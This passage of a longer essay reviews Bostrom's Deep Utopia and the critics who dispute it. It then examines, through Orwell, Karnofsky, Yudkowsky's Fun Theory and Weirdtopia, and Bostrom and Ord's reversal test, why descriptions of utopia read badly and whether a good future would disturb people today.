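Bostrom presents all this as a week of lectures by an older version of himself, with a chapter for each day. Students interrupt, the lights go out, and three friends who slipped in without permission argue about the lectures afterwards at the public baths. The auditorium's name changes from Philip Morris to Exxon to Enron. The last lecture, on Saturday, is in a new FTX Theatre, named after the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022.

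The frame lets Bostrom raise objections through students and friends without having to settle them. It also lets him avoid a conclusion, since a dean cancels the final lecture just before the fictional Bostrom can reveal the meaning of life. Hammerton, who mostly enjoyed the playfulness, found the lack of a proper ending jarring, because Bostrom never returns to the reasons he gave at the start for caring about the subject.

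The book presents two long fables as homework. In one, a fox named Feodor wants to improve life for the animals of the forest, so he and a clever pig try to abolish suffering, but they make no progress. Alexander found only the vaguest connection between this story and the lectures. One possible connection is contrast, since Feodor has far more to strive for than anyone in a solved world but no power to achieve it.

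The other fable is more directly relevant to the plastic utopia. The world's richest man leaves his fortune to his cheap space heater because he thinks it improved his life and the people around him didn't. The trustees can't work out how to benefit an object that has no desires, so they connect it to an AI, and in time it becomes superintelligent. A character then wonders what the trustees should have done if the heater had asked at the beginning to stay a heater. People who could redesign their own desires would be in a similar position, because nobody could tell them what was good for them until they had decided what kind of creature to be.

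Alexander's main regret is that none of Bostrom's stories is set in utopia. A story set there would have tested whether readers could recognise a life in utopia as happy and meaningful. After finishing the book, Alexander wasn't sure he could write one himself.

### What the reviewers dispute

Bostrom assumes that everyone gets a share of the wealth. Smith objects that he mostly neglects class, and doubts that Silicon Valley's rich would redistribute their income to the people of Pakistan or Chad. The journalist Steven Levy raised a similar objection in *Nick Bostrom Has a Plan for Humanity’s ‘Big Retirement’*, a 2026 interview for WIRED, citing the United States as a rich country that denies services to its poor. "You might be right", Bostrom answered, and explained that the book starts from the postulate that everything goes extremely well. A thought experiment can legitimately start there,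 but this means the book isn't evidence that AI will make most people's lives better. Bostrom's answer also doesn't address Smith's other fear, that people who believe in a coming paradise may excuse anything that happens on the way there.

The economist Robin Hanson, in his Overcoming Bias post *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, doubts that creatures like us would stay rich, at peace and in control for long in a world of far more capable beings. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025), gives a reason why the world might not stay solved. Evolution needs only heritable traits that affect how fast things reproduce. Once an advanced AI can copy itself and pass on a stable design, its descendants will multiply as long as they reproduce faster than they die. The energy they can reach is finite, even if they spread at 99.99% of the speed of light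 and use nearly all of it. Beings with no interest in reproducing will therefore still have to compete for resources with those that reproduce, and anyone who wants to turn a mountain into candy, for example, will have to contend with many other superintelligences that have different plans for it.

Schwitzgebel allows that the competition might be friendly, since evolution often rewards cooperation. He also concedes that Bostrom discusses the main limits (positional goods and control over other people), and objects only that Bostrom underplays them. He concludes that life in such a world would not lack challenges, which may be true for the superintelligences. But ordinary humans would be no more useful in a contest between superintelligences than they were in the economy, so they could face the danger without gaining a purpose. His argument therefore gives more reason to doubt that utopia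 would last than to think it would be interesting.

Hanson also thinks Bostrom imagines the wrong inhabitants. Bostrom writes roughly about academics in rich Western countries, but Hanson expects beings in any such future to have very different values. The book contains little about honour, conquest or having countless descendants, which mattered to people in many past societies. Davis goes further and calls it a fantasy that *Homo sapiens* would rule a solved universe with its biology and desires intact. Davis argues that most minds there would be something else, and that Bostrom, a founder of the transhumanist movement, knows this.

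Bostrom's particle accelerator analogy partly answers this. If his aim is to find out what people value now, then present-day people are the right subjects for the thought experiment. But he has also said that life in a solved world might require people to give up or fundamentally rethink some values, so the book can't show what future people will want. Even as a study of present values, it covers a narrow sample, as Hanson's examples show.

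Alexander accepts the set-up but questions whether the substitutes would work. Weightlifting is exciting partly because nobody fully understands talent or training. If a computer could predict from someone's genes and routine exactly how much they would lift in two years, there would be little left to compete over. If people competed in robot bodies, whoever had the most expensive one would win. Religion has a similar weakness, because superintelligent minds might find out which faith, if any, is true, and if one is, going to church could become a routine chore.

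The objection is strong against competitive sport, but many people run marathons knowing almost exactly how long they will take. It also doesn't apply to the grandmother's wish. Alexander's favourite passages briefly mention zones where utopia is suspended, so that a climber who falls really dies. He would extend the idea to places where people forget what they know and farm for a living, or spend a century as Napoleon. Each of these restores real stakes by allowing real harm, and someone would have to decide whether a dying climber may call for rescue. Bostrom barely discusses who would make such rules, although Alexander thinks that this politics might itself give people something to do.

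Hammerton makes the most basic objection, which is that Bostrom doesn't explain how much meaning, pleasure and beauty each count towards a whole life. Without that explanation, if life in deep utopia has less meaning but far more pleasure and beauty, Bostrom can't show that this is a good trade-off. Hammerton suggests in his defence that he never aimed to do technical value theory. But Bostrom's optimism depends on the comparison, and he gives readers who care a great deal about being useful no reason to accept it.

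### A place or a problem

Bostrom describes his subject as "the problem we will face after we have solved all the other problems", a line quoted in the Kirkus review of *Deep Utopia*. He told Clearer Thinking that he wasn't trying to sell utopia, and the book doesn't lay out what one would look like. A reader's *New Book Summary* notes that it also leaves aside the problems of coordination and government that people would have to solve to get there. *Deep Utopia* is therefore more useful as a list of questions to ask about any proposed future than as a proposal. For instance, a plan that promises universal leisure should explain what will make people feel needed. The book comes closest to giving advice with the leisure culture, which schools could begin to teach long before anyone builds a superintelligence.

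Hanson found it hard to care about the question, and Hammerton expected many readers to see it as a low priority. Bostrom replies in the opening pages that civilisation seems to be nearing "a critical juncture" and will soon have to choose what sort of future it wants. He has since sounded more certain of that. In *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning*, Al-Sibai (2025) quotes him as saying of AI that "it's all happening now", and in 2026 Bostrom wrote on his home page that the birth of superintelligence is "presumably not very far off".

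His emphasis has changed too. When Levy asked about the meaning of life, Bostrom said that it was only one of the values in the book, and turned to freeing people from drudgery. He described spending half of one's waking hours on work one neither enjoys nor believes in as "a partial form of slavery". He had also recently written a paper arguing that, for people alive today, developing AI would probably raise life expectancy even if it were quite risky, because everyone is going to die anyway. Bostrom stresses that the paper leaves out future generations and everything else that might count against developing AI. Still, the narrator of the Letter told readers to go slowly until they were wise enough, whereas on the paper's narrow terms, people die in each year of waiting whom the technology might have saved.

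## Why descriptions of utopia read badly

None of the stories in Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* takes place in utopia, and George Orwell would have approved. In "Can Socialists Be Happy?" (1943), published under the name John Freeman, Orwell called all efforts to describe permanent happiness failures. He thought descriptions of heaven had failed as badly as those of utopia, though writers had always been good at describing hell.

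In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly* (2021), Karnofsky dates Orwell's essay to 1948, five years too late. In *George Orwell's Dystopian Socialism*, Farrell (2023) notes that the left-wing weekly *Tribune* ran it in the same issue as Orwell's fourth "As I Please" column, and that issue came out on Christmas Eve 1943. The date explains why Orwell begins with Dickens and the Christmas goose and later turns to the men who will bleed to death in the Russian snow the next day.

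The Cratchits in *A Christmas Carol* sound happy, Orwell says, because for once they have enough to eat. Their happiness depends on the contrast with the poverty outside and on Christmas coming only once a year. He finds descriptions of ideal worlds less appealing. H. G. Wells imagines a world without war, dirt, disease and overwork, which everyone would like to see gone, but Orwell says nobody wants to live in the garden suburb that results. Jonathan Swift attacks human society fiercely in the early parts of *Gulliver's Travels*, but his ideal beings, the rational horses called Houyhnhnms, are dreary, avoid fuss and seem rather glad to die. Orwell concludes that people can't describe happiness, and perhaps can't imagine it, except by contrast. Overworked people, for example, pictured heaven as endless rest. He compares the inventors of utopias to a man with toothache who thinks happiness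 consists in not having toothache.

Orwell was well read, but he draws only on his own reading, so his claim that all descriptions of permanent happiness fail is too strong. The happy people in his examples also have no projects under way. Voltaire's royal lovers feast and hunt, and Rabelais's lucky spirits count gold crowns all day, so Orwell may have shown only that idleness reads badly.

In the essay, Orwell counts the wish to escape a too comfortable world among the sources of fascism. Farrell traces the worry back to *The Road to Wigan Pier*, where Orwell feared that utopians would end up creating "artificial dangers in order to exercise their courage". Bostrom later recommended something close to this, with golf as an example. Orwell's remedy was to stop promising happiness. He wrote that the real aim of socialism was human brotherhood and that trying to foresee the details only confused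 the issue. Farrell suggests that the same caution may explain a scene in *Animal Farm* in which Old Major, the prophetic pig, says he can't describe his dream of an earth without Man. He gives the other animals a song instead, which puts them in the mood for a revolution but has nothing in it about how to run a farm.

### Dull, homogeneous and alien

Karnofsky looked for a social science of ideal societies but found a branch of literary criticism. Most of the utopian visions he found were very old and didn't appeal to him. He concluded that descriptions of utopia go wrong in three ways, of which Orwell had noticed mainly the first.

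Descriptions of utopia sound dull because they leave out conflict. People get satisfaction from overcoming difficulties, or just from struggling with them. Conflict also holds relationships together, since jokes are often at somebody's expense and friends bond by suffering through things together. So a reader who pictures a world without trouble may unknowingly picture one without their friends. In *Characterising utopia* (2020), Ngo similarly complains that transhumanist visions dwell on individual traits such as intelligence and long life, although most people say that relationships are what make their lives meaningful.

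Utopias sound homogeneous because a specific description has to show somebody's way of life, and any one way of life appeals to only a small part of the population. If a writer describes people playing chess and tennis, readers imagine everyone playing chess and tennis and start to wonder who is making them do it. Karnofsky thinks this is why many utopias feel totalitarian.

Descriptions of utopia sound alien because people value many things about their present lives that they couldn't list. A fictional world is also much less detailed than the real one, so something always seems to be missing. People are used to improving things a step at a time, and a world many steps away makes them uneasy even if they would have accepted each step.

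Karnofsky's example is *Walden Two*, a novel by the behavioural psychologist B. F. Skinner about a planned community. Members work four hours a day, choose their jobs and spend the rest of their time on music, books and sport. Karnofsky grants that almost every sentence of this sounds like an improvement, but he pictures fake smiles and people playing tennis half-heartedly while wondering what it's all for. The community also raises children together, forbids personal thanks and employs counsellors who help members follow its code of self-control, which makes it sound to him like *Brave New World*.

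Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* takes the usual ingredients of utopia (wealth, peace and advanced technology) and makes them horrible. Critics admire the novel for this, but Karnofsky suspects it "writes itself", because any detailed future already worries readers and Huxley only had to exaggerate. In one scene, a boy's worst experience of frustrated desire is a wait of nearly four weeks for a girl. In another, a character called the Savage claims the right to be unhappy and even to catch typhoid.

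Huxley's *Brave New World* is weak evidence for Karnofsky's view, because its state manufactures children and has done away with romantic choice. Readers who recoil from that society are judging it correctly, and better prose should not win them over. *Walden Two* is better evidence, although Karnofsky is reacting to Wikipedia's plot summary, and few novels read well in that form.

### What several hundred people said

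Karnofsky also had several hundred people, recruited online, score descriptions of utopias on a five-point scale. He used the most appealing descriptions he could find and some he wrote himself. According to Rory Gillis in *What if AI development goes well*, he asked them which of these worlds they would most like to live in.

No complete utopia averaged as high as 4. The highest-rated was a world set up "to give people freedom", where people may do anything that doesn't interfere with someone else's life, technology has made everything affordable, and everyone feels happy and has strong friendships. It resembles the philosopher Robert Nozick's framework of voluntary communities. Karnofsky hadn't expected it to win, since his respondents overwhelmingly identified with the political left, but a utopia he wrote that centered on government "performed horribly".

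Single features scored much higher than whole worlds. Karnofsky reports in his follow-up essay, *Visualizing Utopia*, that "no one goes hungry", "there is no violent conflict" and "there is no discrimination by race or gender" all scored 4.5 or more.

Karnofsky's essays don't include a score for the present world, so most people might still happily trade their own lives for life in a utopia that scored just below 4. Averages also hide disagreement, since a world that everyone mildly likes can get the same score as one that half the respondents love and half hate. Only the second result would support the idea that specific lifestyles divide people. The respondents were also an online sample with a strong political lean, so they don't represent humanity as a whole.

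Gillis takes the poll as evidence that people dislike utopias with no room for different kinds of lives. That may be right, but the winning text also ends by promising wealth and happiness, which could have attracted votes on their own. A version without those promises still came third, which suggests that freedom was part of the appeal. But even that version says people can buy anything, so voters may have assumed they would have the money.

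Single features score higher than whole worlds because readers can imagine them without changing the rest of their lives. Someone who reads "no one goes hungry" still pictures their own family, town and habits, while a full description replaces all of them. The three high-scoring features also each remove something bad. Orwell had noticed that Wells's readers wanted to abolish everything Wells abolished but didn't want to live in the utopias he described.

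The gap widens as objections add up. Suppose a utopia has ten distinctive customs, each acceptable to 90% of readers. If the objections are independent, only about 35% of readers will accept all ten. Single questions also let people avoid choosing between things they want. A respondent can give full marks to both freedom and equality without deciding how much of one to give up for the other. *Call for submissions choice of futures survey questions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a plan to put many competing goals and risks into one survey and see how people trade them off.

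Robin Hanson has a less flattering explanation, which Karnofsky shares with interest in *Utopia links*. Hanson thinks people praise peace and fraternity because it makes them look good, but "really crave" a fight they can win, so their loyalty to utopia is "paper thin". This would explain why agreeable slogans score well in the survey and descriptions of daily life don't. But the same pattern would appear if the descriptions were just dull, and the survey can't distinguish between the two explanations.

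Some readers don't believe descriptions of utopia. *icely's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post about why people can't picture utopia, opens with Ursula Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas", about a joyful city that depends on the misery of one child. On a popular reading, Le Guin added the child because readers won't accept a happy city without hidden suffering. A commenter pointed out that people have good reason to be wary, since many who preached imminent utopia in the past had bad intentions. Better writing wouldn't remove that suspicion and might increase it.

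### From a world without cancer to pure pleasure

Writers can avoid sounding dull or bossy by promising freedom and abundance in the abstract and letting readers fill in the rest from their own lives. But then the text gives readers nothing to picture, and Karnofsky thinks a vision nobody can picture won't move anyone. If the writer adds detail, readers find the vision dull or bossy again.

Karnofsky gets around this paradox by describing several worlds, ordered by how much of present life they keep, and letting readers find the point where they would be comfortable. The most conservative world is identical to ours except that cancer doesn't exist. Few people object to it or are thrilled by it. Readers can then remove other things they consider plainly bad, such as hunger and racism. In the most radical world, everyone feels maximum pleasure all the time. Karnofsky includes it to mark the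 end of the scale and doesn't expect people to like it.

The worlds in between are more interesting. In the more conservative one, nobody has to work for food or medical care, and people compete to make art, games and scientific discoveries. In one artwork, the audience lives through fifty years of a fictional person's life, including a long marriage and a painful divorce. Soon after the divorce, the character walks into a bar where a band is playing exactly the right song, and the simulation ends. Critics call the whole work a "song". People in this world still get jealous, form cliques and fail at careers they care about. The more radical version is the same, except that meditation and similar practices have given nearly everyone much more equanimity, so failure hurts less. Karnofsky admits that this makes it a bit duller.

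The last step is useful because it makes only one change. It reduces jealousy and disappointment, which sounds like pure gain, but the world becomes less attractive to read about. Karnofsky doesn't expect any one point on the scale to satisfy most readers. He wants them to see utopia as a balance between keeping what they love and fixing what they hate, so that they stop treating their dislike of each example as proof that no good example exists.

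The scale works as an explanation, but it measures only the amount of change. Two people who want the same amount may want opposite changes, as Karnofsky acknowledges when he says that some people want to end economic inequality and others think it important to preserve it. He falls back on a world with four doors, where everyone picks their own utopia and can come back to choose again, but this moves his description back towards abstraction.

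### Fun Theory

Eliezer Yudkowsky had already offered a more hopeful diagnosis: most utopias are badly made. He argued that heavens are designed to sound like good news, and political utopias to show how neatly the author's ideas work. Neither purpose has much to do with what living there would be like. In his Fun Theory essays, he considers what would make a world good to live in. He finished the main run with a summary, *31 Laws of Fun*, which a later *[SEQ RERUN] 31 Laws of Fun* post dates to 26 January 2009. He addressed it to any author or futurist trying to imagine a world where people might want to live. He calls such a world a eutopia, meaning a future that is actually good, whether or not it sounds good.

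The first law is to picture a typical day for someone who has been getting used to utopia for a while. "You'll never have to work again" is wonderful news for a tired peasant, but two months later a life without work might not be much fun. The law is meant to prevent the mistake Orwell described when he compared utopian writers to a man with toothache who thinks happiness means not having toothache.

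Several other rules concern effort. A good future should replace tedious work with better work but keep difficulty, because people need to enjoy doing things as well as succeeding at them. Challenges have to keep changing, since nobody can have the same insight twice. People should become more capable themselves instead of relying on more and more tools they don't understand, as they tend to now. Their actions should have lasting consequences, because otherwise life would be like a series of unconnected video games.

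Yudkowsky also argues that if a very powerful being keeps choosing good outcomes for people, they have little left to do. He prefers stable laws that people can understand and use to arrange their own lives. Extra options can do harm too. A video game with an easier route always in view would probably be less fun, he says, even for a player who never took it. This is a problem for Bostrom's artificial purpose, which assumes that people surrounded by perfect machines can ignore them as easily as a golfer declines to carry the ball to the hole.

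The bored tennis player whom Karnofsky imagined in *Walden Two* shows how the rules work. The first law sets the scene on a Tuesday ten years after she joined, when free afternoons are no longer new to her. She can now beat everyone nearby, so the rule about challenge requires something harder than another friendly match. She and her doubles partner might have spent three years on a style of play that opponents can't yet read, and the partner is thinking of leaving for another team. If they split up, they lose those three years of work, which satisfies the rule about lasting consequences. No machine tells her where to stand, and the community's counsellor, who would normally help her feel better about it, doesn't intervene.

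She still works four hours a day, and nobody in the community is hungry or poor, but readers now have a reason to wonder what happens next. Orwell could fairly answer that the scene still relies on contrast, because she might lose something. But a broken doubles partnership is much less serious than Tiny Tim's tuberculosis. A scene of happiness seems to need some risk of loss, but far less misery than Dickens used.

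So Fun Theory deals well with dullness. It does less about homogeneity, because readers who dislike tennis will dislike this scene too, and a list of laws for everyone's fun invites the same complaint. *Local Ordinances of Fun* (Alicorn, 2012) replies to Yudkowsky's list, using it as a template, and replaces "laws" with "local ordinances" in its title. Yudkowsky didn't think skilled writing could make a good future seem comfortable, because he expected such a future to frighten people from the present. The short story in his series is about a utopia that fails.

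### Poor stories, unappealing descriptions and bad lives

Yudkowsky once assumed that nobody could write a story about a successful future, because writing guides say every scene must end in disaster and nobody in such a future would be in pain. This alarmed him, because if a life of endless success is painful to read about, it might be just as painful to live. He concluded that stories and lives have to meet different standards. People who argue about utopia often miss this distinction and treat "utopias make poor stories", "utopias sound unappealing" and "utopias would be bad to live in" as one claim.

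Television is good evidence against the first claim. When asked for fiction that gives a feel for utopia, Karnofsky suggests *The Great British Baking Show* and *Ted Lasso*, where people compete, fall out and make up, and hardly anyone's troubles involve violence or poverty. A reader suggested the film *Her*, in which a man gets over a break-up by falling in love with his phone's operating system, and the world's larger problems seem to have gone away. Karnofsky calls the comparison a stretch, and the baking show is set in present-day Britain. But millions of people watch its contestants worry about their baking, so a plot evidently doesn't need a war.

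The second claim has the best support. Karnofsky's respondents rated descriptions with no plot, so they can't have marked them down for weak storytelling. Orwell's examples and the reaction to *Walden Two* also support the claim. But the evidence covers only descriptions written so far, and only a few of those have followed anything like Yudkowsky's advice.

There is very little evidence for the third claim, because nobody has lived in a utopia. One LessWrong reply to icely supports it with an analogy. A utopia for cars might be a universe full of car washes with soft brushes, which sounds like a poor use of a universe, and people, like cars, are built for doing things. This is a good argument against a utopia of pure comfort, but not against one where people have plenty to do. Orwell's theory of contrast would be a more serious problem if it applied to experience as well as to books, because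 permanent happiness would then be impossible. Yudkowsky doubts that it does. He argues that pleasure and pain run on different systems in the brain, so pleasure probably keeps its meaning without pain to compare it with.

One of Orwell's own examples also counts against it. He explains that medieval songs about spring were so joyful because spring meant milk, green vegetables and fresh meat after months of salt pork in a smoky hut. Modern people have lost that joy almost completely, but they don't want the salt pork back. A person can lose the pleasure of relief and still be much better off, and a medieval poet who read a description of a supermarket might well have missed how good the supermarket was.

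A direct test of a utopia would be to survey people who had lived there. *Will Earth be a utopia for humans*, a question on a prediction market, defines utopia by a hypothetical survey of this kind. Ten thousand randomly chosen adults from 2023 would spend a year in the future society and fill in an anonymous survey when they got home, and at least four-fifths of those who answered would have to judge it favourably. Even this would be a rough measure, because the visitors would miss their friends and might never get past the novelty, but it would measure what living there is like, which readers' reactions to a description cannot.

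Karnofsky ranks Iain M. Banks's Culture novels with *Star Trek* as perhaps the most successful utopian visions today. At least one detailed utopia therefore appeals to some readers, so Orwell's "invariably unappetising" is too strong. But as Karnofsky points out, most of the action happens where the Culture meets hostile civilisations. The novels' success doesn't show that life within the Culture would hold a reader's attention for a whole book.

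A story that makes a utopia appealing doesn't show that life there would be good. Yudkowsky complains that the humans in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels are hangers-on of the superintelligent Minds, much as the children in C. S. Lewis's Narnia books become spectators once the lion Aslan arrives and does all the work. Someone can enjoy the novels, find the society attractive and still agree with him that its people no longer have the main role in their own lives. He suggests either keeping superintelligences out of the activities humans take part in, or designing human-level minds that aren't bothered by being overshadowed. The second option might make the inhabitants happier, but it would also make them harder for present-day readers to relate to.

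## Whether a truly good future would disturb people today

Karnofsky treats strangeness as a problem with descriptions of utopia, but Yudkowsky thinks a really good future ought to seem strange. In *Eutopia is Scary*, a January 2009 essay in the Fun Theory series, he argues that such a future would frighten people from the present because it is better.

He starts with Benjamin Franklin. If someone dropped Franklin into the early 21st century, he would probably agree that life had improved since his day. Yudkowsky expects that he would also be amazed, disgusted and frightened, three reactions borrowed from the rulebook of a cyberpunk role-playing game. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

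1. A thoughtful person from the 18th century would find our world frightening, although it is better than theirs.
2. A good future will differ from our world at least as much as ours differs from the 18th century.
3. So a good future would frighten us.

Yudkowsky limits his claim to people who arrive "without slow adaptation", and he excludes utopias with a dark secret and good ends reached by cruel means. He thinks it is normal for the future to disturb people from the past in this way, and that we miss this because we look back at history from the present. A film from 1950 in which a man slaps a woman seems more alien to him than *The Lord of the Rings*. We see the past as a series of absurd customs that gave way to normal ones, but people in the past thought their own customs were normal and would have found ours absurd.

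### Better by whose standards

Franklin's reactions to the present would vary. Vaccines would delight him, since he lost a four-year-old son to smallpox and always regretted not having him inoculated. Racial equality before the law might startle a man who had owned slaves, but he ended his life as president of an abolition society, so he had already come partway to accepting it on his own principles. He might never accept present-day sexual customs. Hydrogen bombs would rightly horrify him.

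Racial equality is the kind of example that supports Yudkowsky's first premise. It would shock Franklin at first, but it is better by standards that he held or could have reached by thinking further. If Franklin would never come to accept a change, we may consider it an improvement only because we grew up with it. People in a bad future could approve of their world for the same reason. Yudkowsky's remark about absurd and normal customs explains why we shouldn't trust any generation's approval of itself, including our own.

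Several readers of the essay doubted that Franklin was a fair choice. One pointed out that he had wished to be preserved in Madeira wine to see the future, and guessed that today's world would shock him less than it shocks three-quarters of the people living in it. Another cited Darwin's account of how quickly some islanders took to the modern life of his time, and asked why nobody was looking at real meetings between isolated peoples and the modern world. Those meetings would be useful evidence, but many of them also brought conquest and disease, so it's hard to say how much of the distress was shock at modern life.

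Yudkowsky also chose to compare two periods between which life got much better, at least in rich countries. But someone taken from Vienna in 1900 to Vienna in 1942 would have been amazed, disgusted and frightened too. Great changes shock people whether they are good or bad, so Franklin could not have judged from his fear whether the change was good. Yudkowsky accepts this. He writes that only a very few discomforts come from things getting better, and calls "I shock you therefore I'm right" one of the most annoying of all non-sequiturs.

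The second premise is too broad. Karnofsky's world without cancer would be better than ours, and it would frighten hardly anyone. A good future has to be very different only if the biggest gains come from new ways of living rather than from ending misery. Yudkowsky and Bostrom both believe they do, and they may be right about the best futures. But that supports a narrower conclusion than Yudkowsky's, that some of the best possible futures would frighten a person who arrived in them without warning.

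### One step at a time

A good future might disturb people less if they reached it gradually. Karnofsky agrees that today's world could sound like a horrible dystopia to people who lived a thousand, or even fifty, years ago. But he adds that most changes came gradually, and that a person who lived through three centuries of them one at a time "might feel okay about it".

In the comments under Yudkowsky's essay, one reader tried to name the future that would upset them most, and chose one where sexual fidelity had disappeared and polyamory (having several partners with everyone's knowledge) was the norm. The reader expected to be "disgusted and afraid", but within two years was happily polyamorous. Another commenter who had taken up polyamory said a partner's jealousy had damaged and ended the relationship. The first reader's disgust was a poor guide to what they would later enjoy, but that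 doesn't show that disgust is a poor guide for everyone.

Fading disgust doesn't prove that a change was good, either, because people also get used to bad things such as surveillance, dirty air and cruel bosses. Karnofsky has a better reason to trust gradual change, which is that it lets people choose. He notes in his essay on visualising utopia that many people now treat sex almost as casually as Huxley's characters do in *Brave New World*, yet those who want monogamy generally face little pressure to give it up. He imagines that if the calm of his more radical utopia became easy to attain, many people would choose it and others would stay as they were. He thinks people are "entirely justified" in resisting a leap to a very different world until they have been through a process like that.

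People have two reasons to feel easier about gradual change. They get used to it, and they have a chance to choose to stop if it goes badly. A government or a machine that could get people used to anything would make a change feel normal without giving them that choice.

### Weirdtopia

Yudkowsky tried to write a story set in a good future but disliked the thought of a world that suited only him, so he set out to invent a better world in which he would be out of place. He added any idea he thought of that was arguably good but offended him. One was a ban on talking about science in public, for the same reason that people don't reveal the end of a film. This went against his belief in science as humanity's public knowledge.

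Yudkowsky reports that the resulting world attracted him more than any of his serious proposals, which he had designed to sound safe, with everything voluntary and clear ways to leave. He began to think that getting rid of textbooks might really be a good idea. This could mean that his old preferences were shallow, or equally that an author who spends weeks defending an idea ends up believing it. He saw some of this danger and wondered whether to publish, in case the world had the same effect on readers. He never managed to do the same with a second world.

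Yudkowsky turned the method into an exercise in his next essay, *Building Weirdtopia*. A libertarian can look at either a libertarian's utopia or a libertarian's dystopia and say, "Guess I was right all along." A weirdtopia is a third kind of world that conflicts with the writer's moral views but is still arguably better than the utopia. Yudkowsky completed only the example about science. For five other subjects, including government, sex and the economy, he supplied the utopia and dystopia and left the weirdtopia for readers to fill in. The government entry below uses one reader's answer.

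| | Utopia | Dystopia | Weirdtopia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | Everyone over nine understands Newton and evolution, and great scientists are as famous as rock stars | People find science boring or treasonous, and the state bans stem cell research | Science is secret, so that everybody can make the great discoveries personally, after fearsome initiation rites |
| Government | Nobody may start violence, and voters settle the rest after well-reasoned debate | A tyrant or a small clique holds power through rigged voting machines | A random citizen is president for a year without knowing it, and anything they say that sounds like a decree becomes law afterwards if the constitution allows |

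There is a real argument for the secret-science world. Being told how gravity works is less exciting than working it out, and in this world a stranger who knows only basic science may have done revolutionary work in it. But how much harm the secrecy does depends on what else people still need from science. One reader imagined owning a walkthrough for real life, like the guides that players write for video games, and keeping it locked in a bank except to search it for "cure for cancer". If people still die of cancer, keeping the cure secret is monstrous. Yudkowsky's condition for a loud and scary future is that nobody dies permanently, so he is assuming that medicine can already prevent permanent death.

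The unwitting president is funnier but has less to recommend it. The reader suggests that it couldn't be worse than the present system and that a president who doesn't know about the job can't take bribes, but it isn't clear why the decrees would be any good. Most of the other suggestions in the comments are also strange and come with a very short argument that they are better, or none.

It has become easy to invent such worlds and give arguments for them. A later commenter asked the AI model Claude 4 to write a scary eutopia. In its story, most people have their memories erased every seven years. Maya spends the evening before her erasure reading in her journal about the man she loves, whom she won't recognize in the morning. He wants to fall in love with her again without the old disappointments. Her sister tells her that mental illness has nearly vanished and that wars can't happen because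 nobody inherits a grudge. The story is disturbing and each character has reasons, but a reader can't tell from either whether Maya's world is better than ours.

### What disturbance is worth as evidence

Even if most good futures would disturb people today, a disturbing future isn't necessarily more likely to be good. Suppose that 10% of the futures people might aim for are good, and that 90% of the good ones and 95% of the bad ones would disturb people today. Out of 1,000 futures, 90 of the 100 good ones and 855 of the 900 bad ones would be disturbing. Only 90 of those 945 disturbing futures are good, so learning that a future is disturbing slightly lowers the chance that it is good, from 10% to about 9.5%.

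Of the 55 futures that don't disturb anyone, 10 are good, or about 18%. With these numbers, such a future is still probably bad, but it is nearly twice as likely to be good as a disturbing one.

The figures are made up, and others would give other results. But disturbance can count in a future's favour only if good futures disturb people more often than bad ones do, and Yudkowsky's story about Franklin bears only on how often good futures disturb people. Even if every good future did, the share of disturbing futures that are good would rise only to 100 in 955, or 10.5%. No reassuring future could then be good, so anyone who offered a reassuring vision would be offering a bad future or an imaginary one. Some of Yudkowsky's readers draw this conclusion from the essay, but his argument isn't strong enough to support it, since a cancer-free world is a good future that wouldn't disturb people.

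The assumption that 10% of candidate futures are good matters much more than anyone's reaction to them. MacAskill (2025) argues in *Better Futures* that eutopia is fragile, and titles one chapter "No Easy Eutopia". If only 1% of candidate futures are good and the other figures stay the same, slightly less than 1% of disturbing futures are good.

Whether anyone in a future is having a good time matters more than whether that future is strange. *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, a LessWrong post, counts a future full of weird minds having their own sort of fun as a win, even if a human would struggle to understand the fun. The author fears that AI will instead leave a bleak and desolate universe with no fun in it at all. A visitor from today might find both futures alien, even though only the bleak one would be a loss.

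### Telling bias from caution

People who dislike a strange future may have good reasons, or they may just prefer what they are used to. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, offer a way to tell which. They define status quo bias as an inappropriate preference for an option because it keeps things as they are. They cite a study in which California electricity customers, some with reliable service and others with much worse service, were offered the same six combinations of price and reliability. About 60% of the customers with reliable service chose to keep it, and under 6% chose the cheaper, less reliable service. Among those with unreliable service, 58% chose to keep it, and again under 6% chose the better one. The customers seem to have chosen whatever was familiar.

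The reversal test applies to anything that can go up or down. If people think raising it would be bad, the test is to consider whether lowering it would be good. If they think that would be bad too, they are claiming that the present level happens to be better than anything close to it on either side. Few levels are like that, so they need to explain why this one is, and if they can't, it is reasonable to suspect bias. Bostrom and Ord's main example is intelligence. Many people fear the effects of making everyone cleverer, but almost nobody wants to make everyone a little more stupid.

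Somebody who recoils from Maya's world can apply the test by asking whether it would be good for people today to remember more of their lives than they do. If they think it would, they are objecting to the loss of something they value, not just defending the present amount of memory. If they think more memory would also be bad, they need to explain why the present amount is about right. Similarly, anyone who wishes research were more open than it is now can object to secret science without being suspected of status quo bias.

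Bostrom and Ord describe four explanations that could justify staying put:

- Evolution may already have found the best level, as it probably has for the size of the heart relative to the body.
- The change may cost more than it is worth, which is why the United States might sensibly keep its miles and pounds.
- The possible losses may be much bigger than the possible gains.
- The change may turn people into somebody else, so that those who exist now get nothing from it.

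They add a second test for people who rely on explanations like these. Imagine that poison in the water is about to lower everyone's intelligence, and that a safe gene therapy would permanently raise it by the same amount. Most people would take the therapy. Years later, the poison starts to clear, and everyone is about to become cleverer than they were before the poisoning. Hardly anyone would add more poison to prevent this. If people would accept greater intelligence then, with its drawbacks and risks, it is hard to see why they should refuse the therapy in a world that had never been poisoned.

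Both tests work best for small changes to one thing. Bostrom and Ord admit in a footnote that the verdict is less definite for a very large change, because the best level is more likely to fall within a wide range than a narrow one. Someone can consistently want to live to 120 but not to 100,000. Utopias also change many things at once, so there is no single change to reverse. Clarke (2016) argues that the reversal test is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord believe, and that they overlook one way of answering it.

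In *Rescuing conservatism*, the philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defends a bias towards keeping valuable things, even when something of greater value could replace them. People don't swap an old friend for a slightly better one. On this view, a person could be right to believe that a future would be better than ours and also right to feel sorrow at what it would replace. Cohen's argument works well for friends, languages and cathedrals, which are valuable in themselves, but it gives no reason to keep harmful things such as malaria.

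### The quarrel over honesty

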